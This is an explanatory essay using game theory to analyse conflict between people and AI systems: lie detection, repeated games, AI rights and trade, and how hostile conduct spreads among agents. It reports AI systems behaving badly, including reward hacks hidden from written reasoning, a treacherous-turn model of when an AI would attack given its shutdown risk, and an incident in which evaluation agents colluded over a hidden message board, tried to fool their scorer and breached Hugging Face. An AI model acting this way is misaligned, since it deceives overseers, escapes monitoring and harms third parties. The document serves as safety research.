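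In one model, a sender of one of two types sends a message about which type it is, and a detector checks the message. The detector gives an alarm with probability *β* if the message is false, and with probability *α*, which is no higher than *β*, if it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, then guesses the sender's type. When *α* and *β* are equal, alarms don't help the receiver tell lies from the truth, so the sender's claims are cheap talk, the game-theory term for claims that are costless to make and can't be verified. When *β* is 1 and *α* is 0, the detector catches every lie and never gives a false alarm.

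Detectors that catch most lies encourage more honesty than detectors that rarely give false alarms. But the receiver of a message does best with a detector that misses lies and gives false alarms equally often. Numerical results also suggest that a deceiver sometimes benefits from a more accurate detector.

For example, suppose that 60 percent of AIs are hostile, that all AIs behave well, and that people trust an AI only if it is more likely to be friendly than hostile. A poor detector flags 40 percent of hostile AIs and 20 percent of friendly ones. Even among the unflagged AIs, 53 percent are hostile, so people trust none of them. A better detector flags 70 percent of hostile AIs and 10 percent of friendly ones. Now only a third of the unflagged AIs are hostile, so people trust them all. A hostile AI's chance of being trusted rises from zero to 30 percent. People still gain overall because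 they can now use most of the friendly AIs, but they also trust some hostile ones that they would previously have rejected.

The model of Pawlick and colleagues fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong, as a network defender might want a hacker to mistake real computers for decoys and decoys for real computers. A friendly AI, however, would want people to guess right. The model also treats the detector's accuracy as fixed, but developers can reduce that accuracy by training an AI against the detector.

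### Penalizing what a model writes

Google reported an example of such damage in October 2026. Models in training sometimes earn a high score through shortcuts, known as *reward hacks*, instead of doing the task as intended. A model may mention the shortcut in its written reasoning, which lets people catch it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

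In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a model's behaviour got worse while its reasoning made it seem much improved. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

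In terms of the lie-detection game, the detector's chance of catching a shortcut fell from about 89 to 64 percent. If a fifth of a model's solutions are shortcuts and it never mentions hacking in an honest one, the share of shortcuts among solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking would rise from 2.7 to 8.3 percent.

The result is more likely to be a side effect of training than strategic concealment. Training makes whatever lowers a model's score less common, and here the penalty fell partly on mentions of hacking, so the model could have dropped them without anticipating what a reader would do. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in the other run. Better evidence of strategy would be a model that mentions its shortcuts only when it expects nobody to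 read its reasoning.

Selection can produce deceptive behaviour without any reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to weed out fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except those. They behaved as a hostile type would in a pooling equilibrium, without being aware of the tests.

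A signalling model can therefore predict the behaviour people will see even if it is wrong about the cause. The cause still affects what developers should do. If the silence is a side effect of the penalty, they can avoid it by leaving the reasoning out of the grading, and Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. If a model were hiding its shortcuts on purpose, removing the penalty would not be enough, because the model would still have a reason to hide them from anyone who might shut it down or retrain it.

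## Does repeated dealing keep an AI cooperative, or only delay an attack?

People and an AI that works for them would deal with each other many times, so either side could respond to what the other did earlier. This can keep two hostile players at peace for as long as both survive, but it is much less reliable when one attack can end the relationship for good.

### When the victim can hit back

In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game many times, so each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves. Suppose humans and an AI play Salib and Goldstein's Prisoner's Dilemma once a month. Each side gets 3000 in a month of peace and 1000 in a month when both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5000 and its victim gets 0. Both sides follow *grim trigger*, a strategy of keeping the peace until the other side attacks and then attacking in every later month.

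Let *g* be the discount factor. Permanent peace is worth 3000/(1 − *g*) to each side. A side that attacks now gets 5000 this month and 1000 in every later month, which is worth 5000 + 1000*g*/(1 − *g*). Peace is at least as good if

3000/(1 − *g*) ≥ 5000 + 1000*g*/(1 − *g*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *g* gives 3000 ≥ 5000 − 4000*g*, so *g* must be at least 0.5. A player that values next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's will keep the peace, even though attacking is the dominant strategy in a single round.

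The folk theorem in game theory generalizes this result. It applies to patient players who don't know which round will be the last. Roughly, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs possible in the game, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone, which here is 1000. Peace is one such outcome. In another, the humans attack every second month and the AI puts up with it, for averages of 4000 and 1500. Permanent war is also an equilibrium, because neither side gains by being the only one to stop. The theorem therefore shows that peace is possible, but not how likely it is. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview, Filan (2025) raises this large number of equilibria as a reason to doubt that repeated dealing will lead to peace.

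Grim trigger also ends cooperation permanently after a single mistake. If there is a 1 percent chance each month that one side mistakes a harmless fault for an attack, peace will last about eight years on average. Cooperation survives such mistakes under a more forgiving strategy, but an opponent then has less reason to fear retaliation.

### When an attack is final

The threat of permanent war only works if the victim survives to carry it out. Suppose an AI could remove humans from the game with one attack and then collect 5000 every month. Attacking would be worth 5000/(1 − *g*) and peace 3000/(1 − *g*), so the AI would attack whatever its discount factor *g*.

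One remedy is a punishment that would take effect even if no people survived to impose it. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand" system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They expect this to harm an AI more than it would harm people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. If it cut the AI's income after a victory from 5000 to less than 3000 a month, the AI would do better to keep the peace. But the system might go off by mistake, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable it first.

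### A known last round

Repetition can fail to prevent attacks even if both sides would survive one. Suppose both know that their dealings will end after ten months. In the tenth month there is no future peace to protect, so both attack. Since they will attack in the tenth month whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so both attack in the first.

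In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson and their colleagues showed that a little doubt about the other player can stop this unravelling. Suppose people decide each month whether to use an AI. They get 1 if it behaves well, −1 if it betrays them and 0 if they don't use it. A friendly AI always behaves well. A hostile AI gets 1 for behaving well and 2 for betraying them, after which people never use it again.

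In the last month, a hostile AI will betray anyone who uses it, so people use the AI only if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be friendly. One month earlier, a hostile AI has some reason to behave well so that people will use it again, and people need only a 25 percent chance that it is friendly. Each additional month halves the chance they need. In a 100-month game, people who think there is only a 1 percent chance that the AI is friendly will still use it at first. A hostile AI will then behave perfectly for 93 months and might betray them only in the last seven. The dangerous period is still seven months in a 1,000-month game.

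In this example, repeated dealing delays the betrayal, and people get years of good service in the meantime, but they learn nothing about which type of AI they have. The result also suggests that telling an AI when it will be retired is risky, because the AI then knows which round is its last.

### Choosing the date of an attack

If an attack is final, a hostile AI has to decide when to make its one attempt. Mathematicians call this a *stopping problem*. Suppose for now that the AI cares only about winning, so it gains nothing while it waits. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5 percent risk of shutdown per step, a victory one step later is worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, as much as a victory now. Waiting a step is better only if it raises the AI's chance of success by more than about 6 percent of its current value, since 1/0.94 is about 1.06.

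For example, suppose the AI's chance of success starts at 10 percent and rises by two percentage points per step. At 20 percent, waiting another step would raise its chance by a tenth, to 22 percent, so it waits. At 32 percent, another step would raise its chance by only a sixteenth, to 34 percent. That is slightly too little to justify waiting, so it attacks. The table shows the same calculation for other shutdown risks.

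| Shutdown risk per step | Growth needed to make waiting pay | Chance of success when the AI attacks | Chance that the AI ever attacks | Chance that the AI ever wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 32% | 57% | 18% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 18% | 66% | 12% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

A higher risk of shutdown makes the AI attack earlier, when it is weaker. At a 20 percent risk, the AI is certain to attack but succeeds only one time in ten. At 1 percent, it waits until it cannot lose. People who respond to danger by shutting down more systems may therefore see more attacks but fewer successful ones, although even a failed attack could do great harm.

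The AI will wait longer if it also benefits from peace. Suppose it earns 1 for every step it runs, as in Saklakov's model, and loses nothing by fighting. At a shutdown risk of 5 percent, it now waits until its chance of success reaches 50 percent instead of 32 percent.

In Saklakov's model, by contrast, the AI attacks at once or never. Its attack is certain to succeed from the start, so waiting cannot improve its chances and only exposes it to shutdown. Salib and Goldstein likewise expect an "immediate" conflict between humans and an AI without rights, but they use the word loosely, since each side would gain by taking time to plan as long as it could still strike first.

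The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the delayed attack its usual name, the *treacherous turn*, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The stopping problem supports the idea that good behaviour may come from weakness, but there the AI attacks when further growth is no longer worth the risk of waiting, which may be long before it is likely to win.

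### Why a right not to be shut down may not be enough

Since an AI's shutdown risk gives it a reason to attack, the law could forbid people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be deleted, permanently turned off or reprogrammed. Such an AI's owner could still make it work almost entirely for human goals, which they call exploitation. Their payoffs for this arrangement, with the humans' first, are:

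| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The AI gets a higher payoff from obeying humans who exploit it than from fighting them (1500 versus 1000), and humans get a higher payoff from exploiting an obedient AI than from leaving it alone (3500 versus 3000). In the only equilibrium, humans exploit the AI and it obeys. Peace depends on this exploitation, because an AI left alone would get 5000 by attacking humans.

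The arrangement is fragile because it depends on how much humans would get by attacking an AI that does not resist. That payoff is 5000, which is divided into the 3500 and 1500. If it were only 3999, the original game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no division would work. The AI would need more than 1000 to obey, which would leave the humans with less than the 3000 they could get by ignoring the AI.

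The AI also has little reason to believe that the right will last. Whatever it gains from the right comes out of the humans' share, so they always have a reason to take the right back. If the AI is becoming stronger, they may also want to strike before the balance of power shifts.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. These rights would let people and AIs trade, even though a peace treaty between them would be unenforceable, since there might be no court left to punish a breach. For example, people might sell an AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for a new vaccine, and then make another deal.

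In the example, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5 if there is no court, while an honest buyer gets 3. A court that can enforce payment and impose legal costs cuts the cheating buyer's payoff to 2. The other two rights, to own property and to sue, protect what the AI earns. Without property rights, the AI's owner could take the proceeds, and without the right to sue, people could extort better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

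Filan asked Salib why reputation could not serve the same purpose, since customers often trust companies they would never bother to sue. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal. But he argued that it works best in small communities where the same people keep dealing with each other, and that an AI's reputation would not stop its legal owner from emptying its accounts.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5000, so cooperation earns more than an attack after 1,667 trades. This calculation ignores discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But to a player with discount factor *g*, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − *g*). At a discount factor of 0.99 that is 300, so no number of trades would be enough, and the factor has to be above 0.9994 for trade to be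 worth more than an attack. Even an AI that did not discount the future would need the risk of shutdown to be below 0.06 percent per trade. The payoffs are only illustrative, but trade prevents an attack only if its value is large compared with what an attack would seize.

The model also assumes that an attack replaces whatever the attacker has already earned. In a smaller example, an attack is worth 10 and each of three trades is worth 4, so trading three times earns 12, more than an attack. If the AI could keep its earnings, it could trade twice, attack in the third round and finish with 18. Humans would foresee this and cooperation would unravel. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires dealings with no predetermined end.

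Even when trade is valuable enough to make peace an equilibrium, the game is a Stag Hunt, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium too. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, a side that thinks the other is as likely to attack as to trade will trade only if peace is worth more than 6000, which takes 2,000 trades. They would therefore grant AIs rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People would be giving up the chance to exploit weaker systems, so AIs would have some reason to believe that people meant to cooperate.

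They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Unlike these people, an AI might expect to become so capable that it would no longer need the other group.

### How long would the gains last?

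An AI that keeps improving may eventually have nothing to gain from people. Filan argued that if both sides foresee this, they may fight early. Salib said listeners should be "medium worried". He agreed that a predictable date for war in the near future would lead to war now, but thought a very distant or uncertain date might not. His proposal works only if neither side is sure that trade will end.

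When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that much depends on whether humans keep a comparative advantage in producing some goods. People can have one even if the AI is better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for its own goals. If it were short of energy, people would be competing with it for that energy, and it could gain by letting them starve.

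Filan pointed out that wages could still fall below what people need to live on, or that a very advanced AI might find it harder to explain a job to a human than to do it. Salib accepted that either could happen. People might also gain little from the trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) analyses a model economy in which more powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to humans or weaker AIs in any equilibrium. If that were right, people would lose little by ending the trade, and the AI would have good reason to expect them to end it.

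Trade could also strengthen the AI. Filan imagined an AI that receives chips in exchange for medical treatment, then uses them to prepare for war before treating anyone. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed or feared people. They would try to prevent this by denying AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, and by making the AIs' other rights conditional on not buying weapons or political influence.

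They argue that, at worst, rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise come at once. This follows only if people and AIs already face a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, peace was already possible without rights, so granting them could help cause a war that might never have happened. Delay can also benefit a growing AI. In the stopping problem, an AI with a low shutdown risk waited until it was certain to win.

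*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AIs have inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and of the computing resources they need to exist. The paper addresses the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept such a contract only because cooperation was initially its safest option, and argues that the AI would have several rational reasons to stay loyal.

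Alexander and Simon argue that the law would still allow people to switch off an AI that had rights, provided they followed due process, because it already balances one party's rights against another's. If due process protected well-behaved AIs from arbitrary shutdown, they would have less reason to attack, but a hostile AI that behaved well would also have more time to prepare.

### If the AI could simply take what it wants

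Even an AI that could rob people without punishment might not take everything. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) starts with an AI that needs zinc and can buy it from people or steal it. People can deter theft if they can impose a severe enough penalty and if doing so would harm them less than tolerating the theft. The paper then considers what happens as people lose the ability to deter theft.

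If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, the AI has a reason to take less so that they will stay. Even if they can't leave, a patient AI can earn more by taxing them than by ruining them. Suppose people produce 100 a year, and will keep doing so if the AI takes 40 but will produce nothing more if it takes everything. With a discount factor of *g*, taxing them is worth 40/(1 − *g*), which is more than 100 whenever *g* is above 0.6.

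People also have leverage because an AI cannot steal goods they have not yet produced. If they threaten to produce only enough to survive, the AI may have to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that does not care about the future and that people can neither punish nor escape.

This argument holds only if people produce something the AI cannot get more cheaply without them, so it is open to the same doubts as the argument from trade. The resulting peace could also be grim. People would avoid extinction but lose control if, for example, they had to give 40 percent of their output to an AI they could not remove.

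### How language models play repeated games

Researchers have tested language models in repeated games for points. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 behaved like a grim-trigger player, never cooperating again once its opponent had defected (made the uncooperative choice). In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh entered models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, or better. They tended not to defect first, and they retaliated when provoked but were willing to forgive. When an opponent changed its strategy mid-game, they adapted within a few rounds.

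Models may recognize a famous game from their training data, so experimenters often disguise it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, offers the models a choice between "blue" and "yellow".

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt included the number of rounds (ten) and all the earlier moves. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how four models responded to an opponent's previous move.

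| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude and Gemini both punish defection, though Claude forgives a little more often. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its opponent does, as the unravelling argument predicts. Llama cooperates more often with opponents that have just defected, which no standard strategy explains.

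The models also differed in how they treated the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than 54 percent of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Affonso reports that Gemini 3 models often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" in their written reasoning until the ninth round, then switched to "strategic" and "defect". Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation models of Kreps and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that defecting only in the last round is the best reply to any opponent that copies one's previous move.

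Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not apply backward induction to these choices. Its cooperation rate had fallen from nearly 100 percent in the first round, but not necessarily because the end was approaching. It played against fixed strategies, some of which defect often, and it rarely cooperates with an opponent that has just defected.

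These experiments are better evidence about whether models look ahead to a last round than about whether they would attack people. Defecting reduced the opponent's score by a few points, and no opponent could shut the model down. Affonso also ran only one trial of each pairing for the most advanced models.

Cooperation rates changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations. An operator who has learned to trust one version therefore has little reason to expect its replacement to behave the same way.

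## How does hostile conduct spread among many AI agents?

A company may run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, and an attack by a few could end with most of them taking part. Models of crowds suggest two ways this could happen. Agents may attack because others are attacking, or they may each respond separately to the same news. The two processes can look alike from outside, but an operator would have to stop each one differently.

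### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes people who choose between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, when the costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before joining becomes worthwhile for them.

An agent's threshold is the number of other agents that must attack before it does. If 100 AI agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them eventually attack. The agent with a threshold of 0 attacks first, which is enough for the agent with a threshold of 1. Their two attacks are enough for the next agent, and so on. If the agent with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first agent would attack, because every other agent would be waiting for at least two attackers.

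The average threshold is 49.5 in the group where everyone attacks and 49.51 in the group where only one agent does, so a developer who measured the agents' average readiness to attack would find almost no difference between the two. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* revisits this sensitivity to small random differences as a possible reason why collective behaviour is so hard to predict.

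In the second group, the spread restarts if any of the 99 waiting agents attacks by mistake, because there are then two attackers and everyone else follows in turn. If each waiting agent had a 1 percent chance of such a mistake in each round, the chance of at least one mistake in the first round would be 63 percent.

The model assumes that each attack makes the next one more attractive. This could be true of AI agents if operators can shut down only a few at a time, because each attacker is then less likely to be shut down as more agents attack. The situation is then like a Stag Hunt with many players, in which everyone staying peaceful and everyone attacking can both be stable.

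### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented attack by a large group of AI agents took place in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string, known as a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the main model involved was an internal research model, and the models ran with reduced safeguards.

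OpenAI later let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research study about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. Many had impossible tasks; ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

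Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer or alter the transcripts. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

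Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

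The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they obtained their flags. The published benchmark does check this, but OpenAI's version did not, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Graber quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

For 32 hours on July 9 and 10, about 22 percent of the agents on the board at any time were taking part in the attack. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon about 90 percent were taking part. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the evaluation shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Graber counts 684 attackers among the 1,206 agents in METR's data file.

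The attack followed earlier warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents in training began leaving each other messages in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to activity that staff traced to an improvised message board, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

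The agents' conduct escalated, but there is little sign that they were radicalized. Most still wanted a passing score, though many also wanted to help the group. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it".

### An agent's choice to attack

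Graber models the attack as a *mean field game*, in which each of many similar agents responds to the overall state of the group rather than to particular individuals. The model begins once an agent has joined the board and seen a flag it was not supposed to have.

Let *b* be the probability the agent assigns to the scorer checking how it obtained the flag. If the agent does nothing more, it passes only if there is no check, so its chance of passing is 1 − *b*. Joining the board therefore helps an agent with an impossible task, which would otherwise have no chance of passing, but hurts an agent that could have solved its task honestly. This fits OpenAI's finding, which Graber cites, that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved.

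The agent then decides when to attack, if at all, before its time runs out. As with an AI choosing the date of a takeover, this is a stopping problem. Three quantities matter in each hour of an attack:

- *h* is the chance, as the agent sees it, that someone catches it and shuts it down, so that it fails.
- *s* is the chance that it manages to fix its own record, so that it is sure to pass.
- *c* is the value it places on helping the group find a fix that would work for everyone. This rises with the number of agents on the board, because more of them would benefit.

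Fixing the record raises the agent's chance of passing from 1 − *b* to 1, a gain of *b*. Being shut down lowers it from 1 − *b* to 0, a loss of 1 − *b*. An hour of attacking is therefore worthwhile if

*b*(*s* + *c*) > (1 − *b*)*h*.

The gain depends on the agent's belief, on how much an attack can change the record, and on the danger of detection. Solving for *b* gives the belief an agent needs before it will attack:

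*b* > *h*/(*h* + *s* + *c*).

Graber proves that if all agents share a belief at or below this threshold, calculated with the board at its fullest, none of them will ever attack, whatever the others do. If their shared belief is above the threshold, at least some agents attack, provided they are present while the board is full enough.

If *h* is 8 percent an hour and *s* and *c* are 1 percent each, an agent must be more than 80 percent sure that the scorer checks. The table shows how this threshold changes with the other numbers.

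| Situation | *h* | *s* | *c* | Agent attacks if its belief is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8% | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| After one discovery | 8% | 7% | 1% | 50% |
| After a second discovery | 8% | 23% | 1% | 25% |
| At the start, with better detection | 38% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Nobody can alter the record | 8% | 0 | 0 | never attacks |

An agent that is 60 percent sure does not attack at the start, because the expected gain from an hour of attacking is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 points. After the first discovery, the expected gain rises to 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 points, so the agent attacks. Its aims and its belief about the scorer are the same as before, and it has learned only that an attack can achieve more.

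A stricter evaluation can therefore be more dangerous. The more firmly agents believe they will be checked, the more they gain by tampering with the evidence. Agents that are sure nobody will check have no reason to attack, but an evaluation that announces it won't check can't detect cheating. Graber's preferred remedy is to keep the record where no agent can alter it. This works unless agents are certain they will be checked, provided they see some danger in attacking. Operators can also plant decoy passwords that trigger an alarm when an agent uses them, which raises *h*.

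### When more attackers make waiting better

In Granovetter's model, each attacker encourages the next, but in Graber's basic model, an attacker usually gives the others a reason to wait. If the attackers find a method that fixes everyone's record, an agent that stayed out benefits as much as one that took part, without having risked being caught.

Suppose an agent has ten hours left and is 60 percent sure the scorer checks. Each hour it attacks, it has a 4 percent chance of fixing its own record and a 2 percent chance of being shut down. It gives no weight to the group's benefit, so *c* is zero. If nobody else attacks, attacking now raises its chance of passing from 40 percent to 52 percent. If many others attack and together have a 20 percent chance an hour of finding a general method, attacking now lowers its chance of passing from 92 percent to 88 percent. In that case it does better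 to wait, though it may still attack near the end if no method has appeared.

Economists call choices like these *strategic substitutes*, because each player's action makes the same action less attractive to others. On its own, this effect should slow the spread of an attack. Yet most of the agents on the board joined within a day, much like depositors in a bank run.

A shared discovery can produce such a rush without any contagion. In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, each has a different estimate of how likely the scorer is to check, and the estimates are spread evenly from 1 to 100 percent. The example keeps *c* fixed and ignores the chance of a general method, so no agent's choice affects another's. At the start, the threshold in the table is 80 percent, and 20 agents attack. When someone posts the first discovery, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and 30 more agents join. The second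 discovery brings in another 25, for a total of 75. The same increases could occur if each group were copying the one before.

Graber also considered the case where the attackers make the discoveries themselves. More attackers would then find useful methods sooner, which would make attacking more attractive, as in Granovetter's model. With one set of invented numbers and a belief of 40 percent, the game has two equilibria, one where nobody attacks and one where 70 percent of the agents do. An attack can continue at beliefs too weak to have started it, so an operator trying to prevent one by changing what agents believe must do so before it starts.

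### What the model got wrong

METR published the times at which each of the 1,206 agents read the board, joined the attack and stopped running. Graber fed the agents' arrival and departure times into the model and tested whether it could reproduce the attack. The table compares the basic model, in which all agents share one belief, with a later version in which agents have different beliefs and do not affect one another.

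| | Record | Basic model | Differing beliefs, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking on July 9 and 10 | steady at 22% | never steady | steady at 21% |
| Half of those present are attacking | July 11, 9:30 | July 11, 9:30 | July 11, 11:30 |
| Most agents to join in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Share attacking late on July 11 | 92% | 71% | 83% |

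The basic model gets the size of the attack and the hour of the rush about right, but it can't explain why a fifth of the agents attacked for more than a day while the rest held back. It also predicts that too many agents join at once, because in the model they all share a belief and learn of each change at the same moment. An S-shaped curve with no theory behind it fits the growth in the number of attackers better.

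In the next versions, the attackers produce the discoveries, but these models got the timing wrong. When the model allowed a single discovery, it typically came 11 hours after the rush it was supposed to cause. A version in which knowledge built up gradually was late by a median of 20 hours. Agents in these models expect others to make progress, so they wait instead of contributing.

In the actual incident, a few agents made the important discoveries and coordinated much of the work. The agent that found working Hugging Face credentials also found how to read files on the company's servers. Another, which gained deeper access that afternoon, quickly became a coordinator. A third sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Graber concludes that the model describes the hundreds of agents that responded to discoveries, but not the few that made them.

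The later version therefore takes the times of six discoveries from the record. It tracks the growth of the attack with about half the error of the S-shaped curve. The attack starts with the agents most convinced that the scorer checks. Others join as discoveries lower the threshold, and the least convinced never join. The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Graber chose the distribution of beliefs to match the attack and has no measurements of what the agents believed. The model also can't forecast when the next attack will surge, because it needs the discovery times as input.

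Graber's waiting effect also depends on agents leaving the risky work to others, but Wijk and colleagues found that, judging by their written reasoning, the agents didn't seem to do this. Many took on a task for the group without much thought about whether it would help them. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, sometimes after other agents pressured them. One agreed to end its run with a lot of time left, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

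### Cheating that spreads by example

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how what agents see changes what they do, which can't be determined from the records of one incident. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Each was told not to write code specially to pass the test, and to stop and report a task that it couldn't complete. Passing the faulty test therefore counted as cheating.

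Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round, and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats appeared in the record:

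| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These figures resemble a set of thresholds. About 9 percent of the GPT-4.1 agents cheat without an example, and most of the others cheat after seeing just one. If agents start independently at that rate, a team of four has a 31 percent chance of containing at least one agent that cheats unprompted, and a team of 16 has a 78 percent chance. Cheating would then be more likely to spread through larger teams, even though their individual agents are no more prone to cheat. The resemblance is loose, because an agent's choice in these experiments may be partly random and no agent has been shown to have a fixed threshold.

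Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Every network included one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That gap may partly reflect other differences between the agents, because Vaid assigned only the planted cheater's neighbours to see cheating.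 The experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing cheating causes agents to cheat.

Honest agents could slow the spread by warning others. When they posted warnings in the networks, cheating reached only 12 percent. In small teams where the record didn't label the cheat, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. Warnings did much less once the check had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated.

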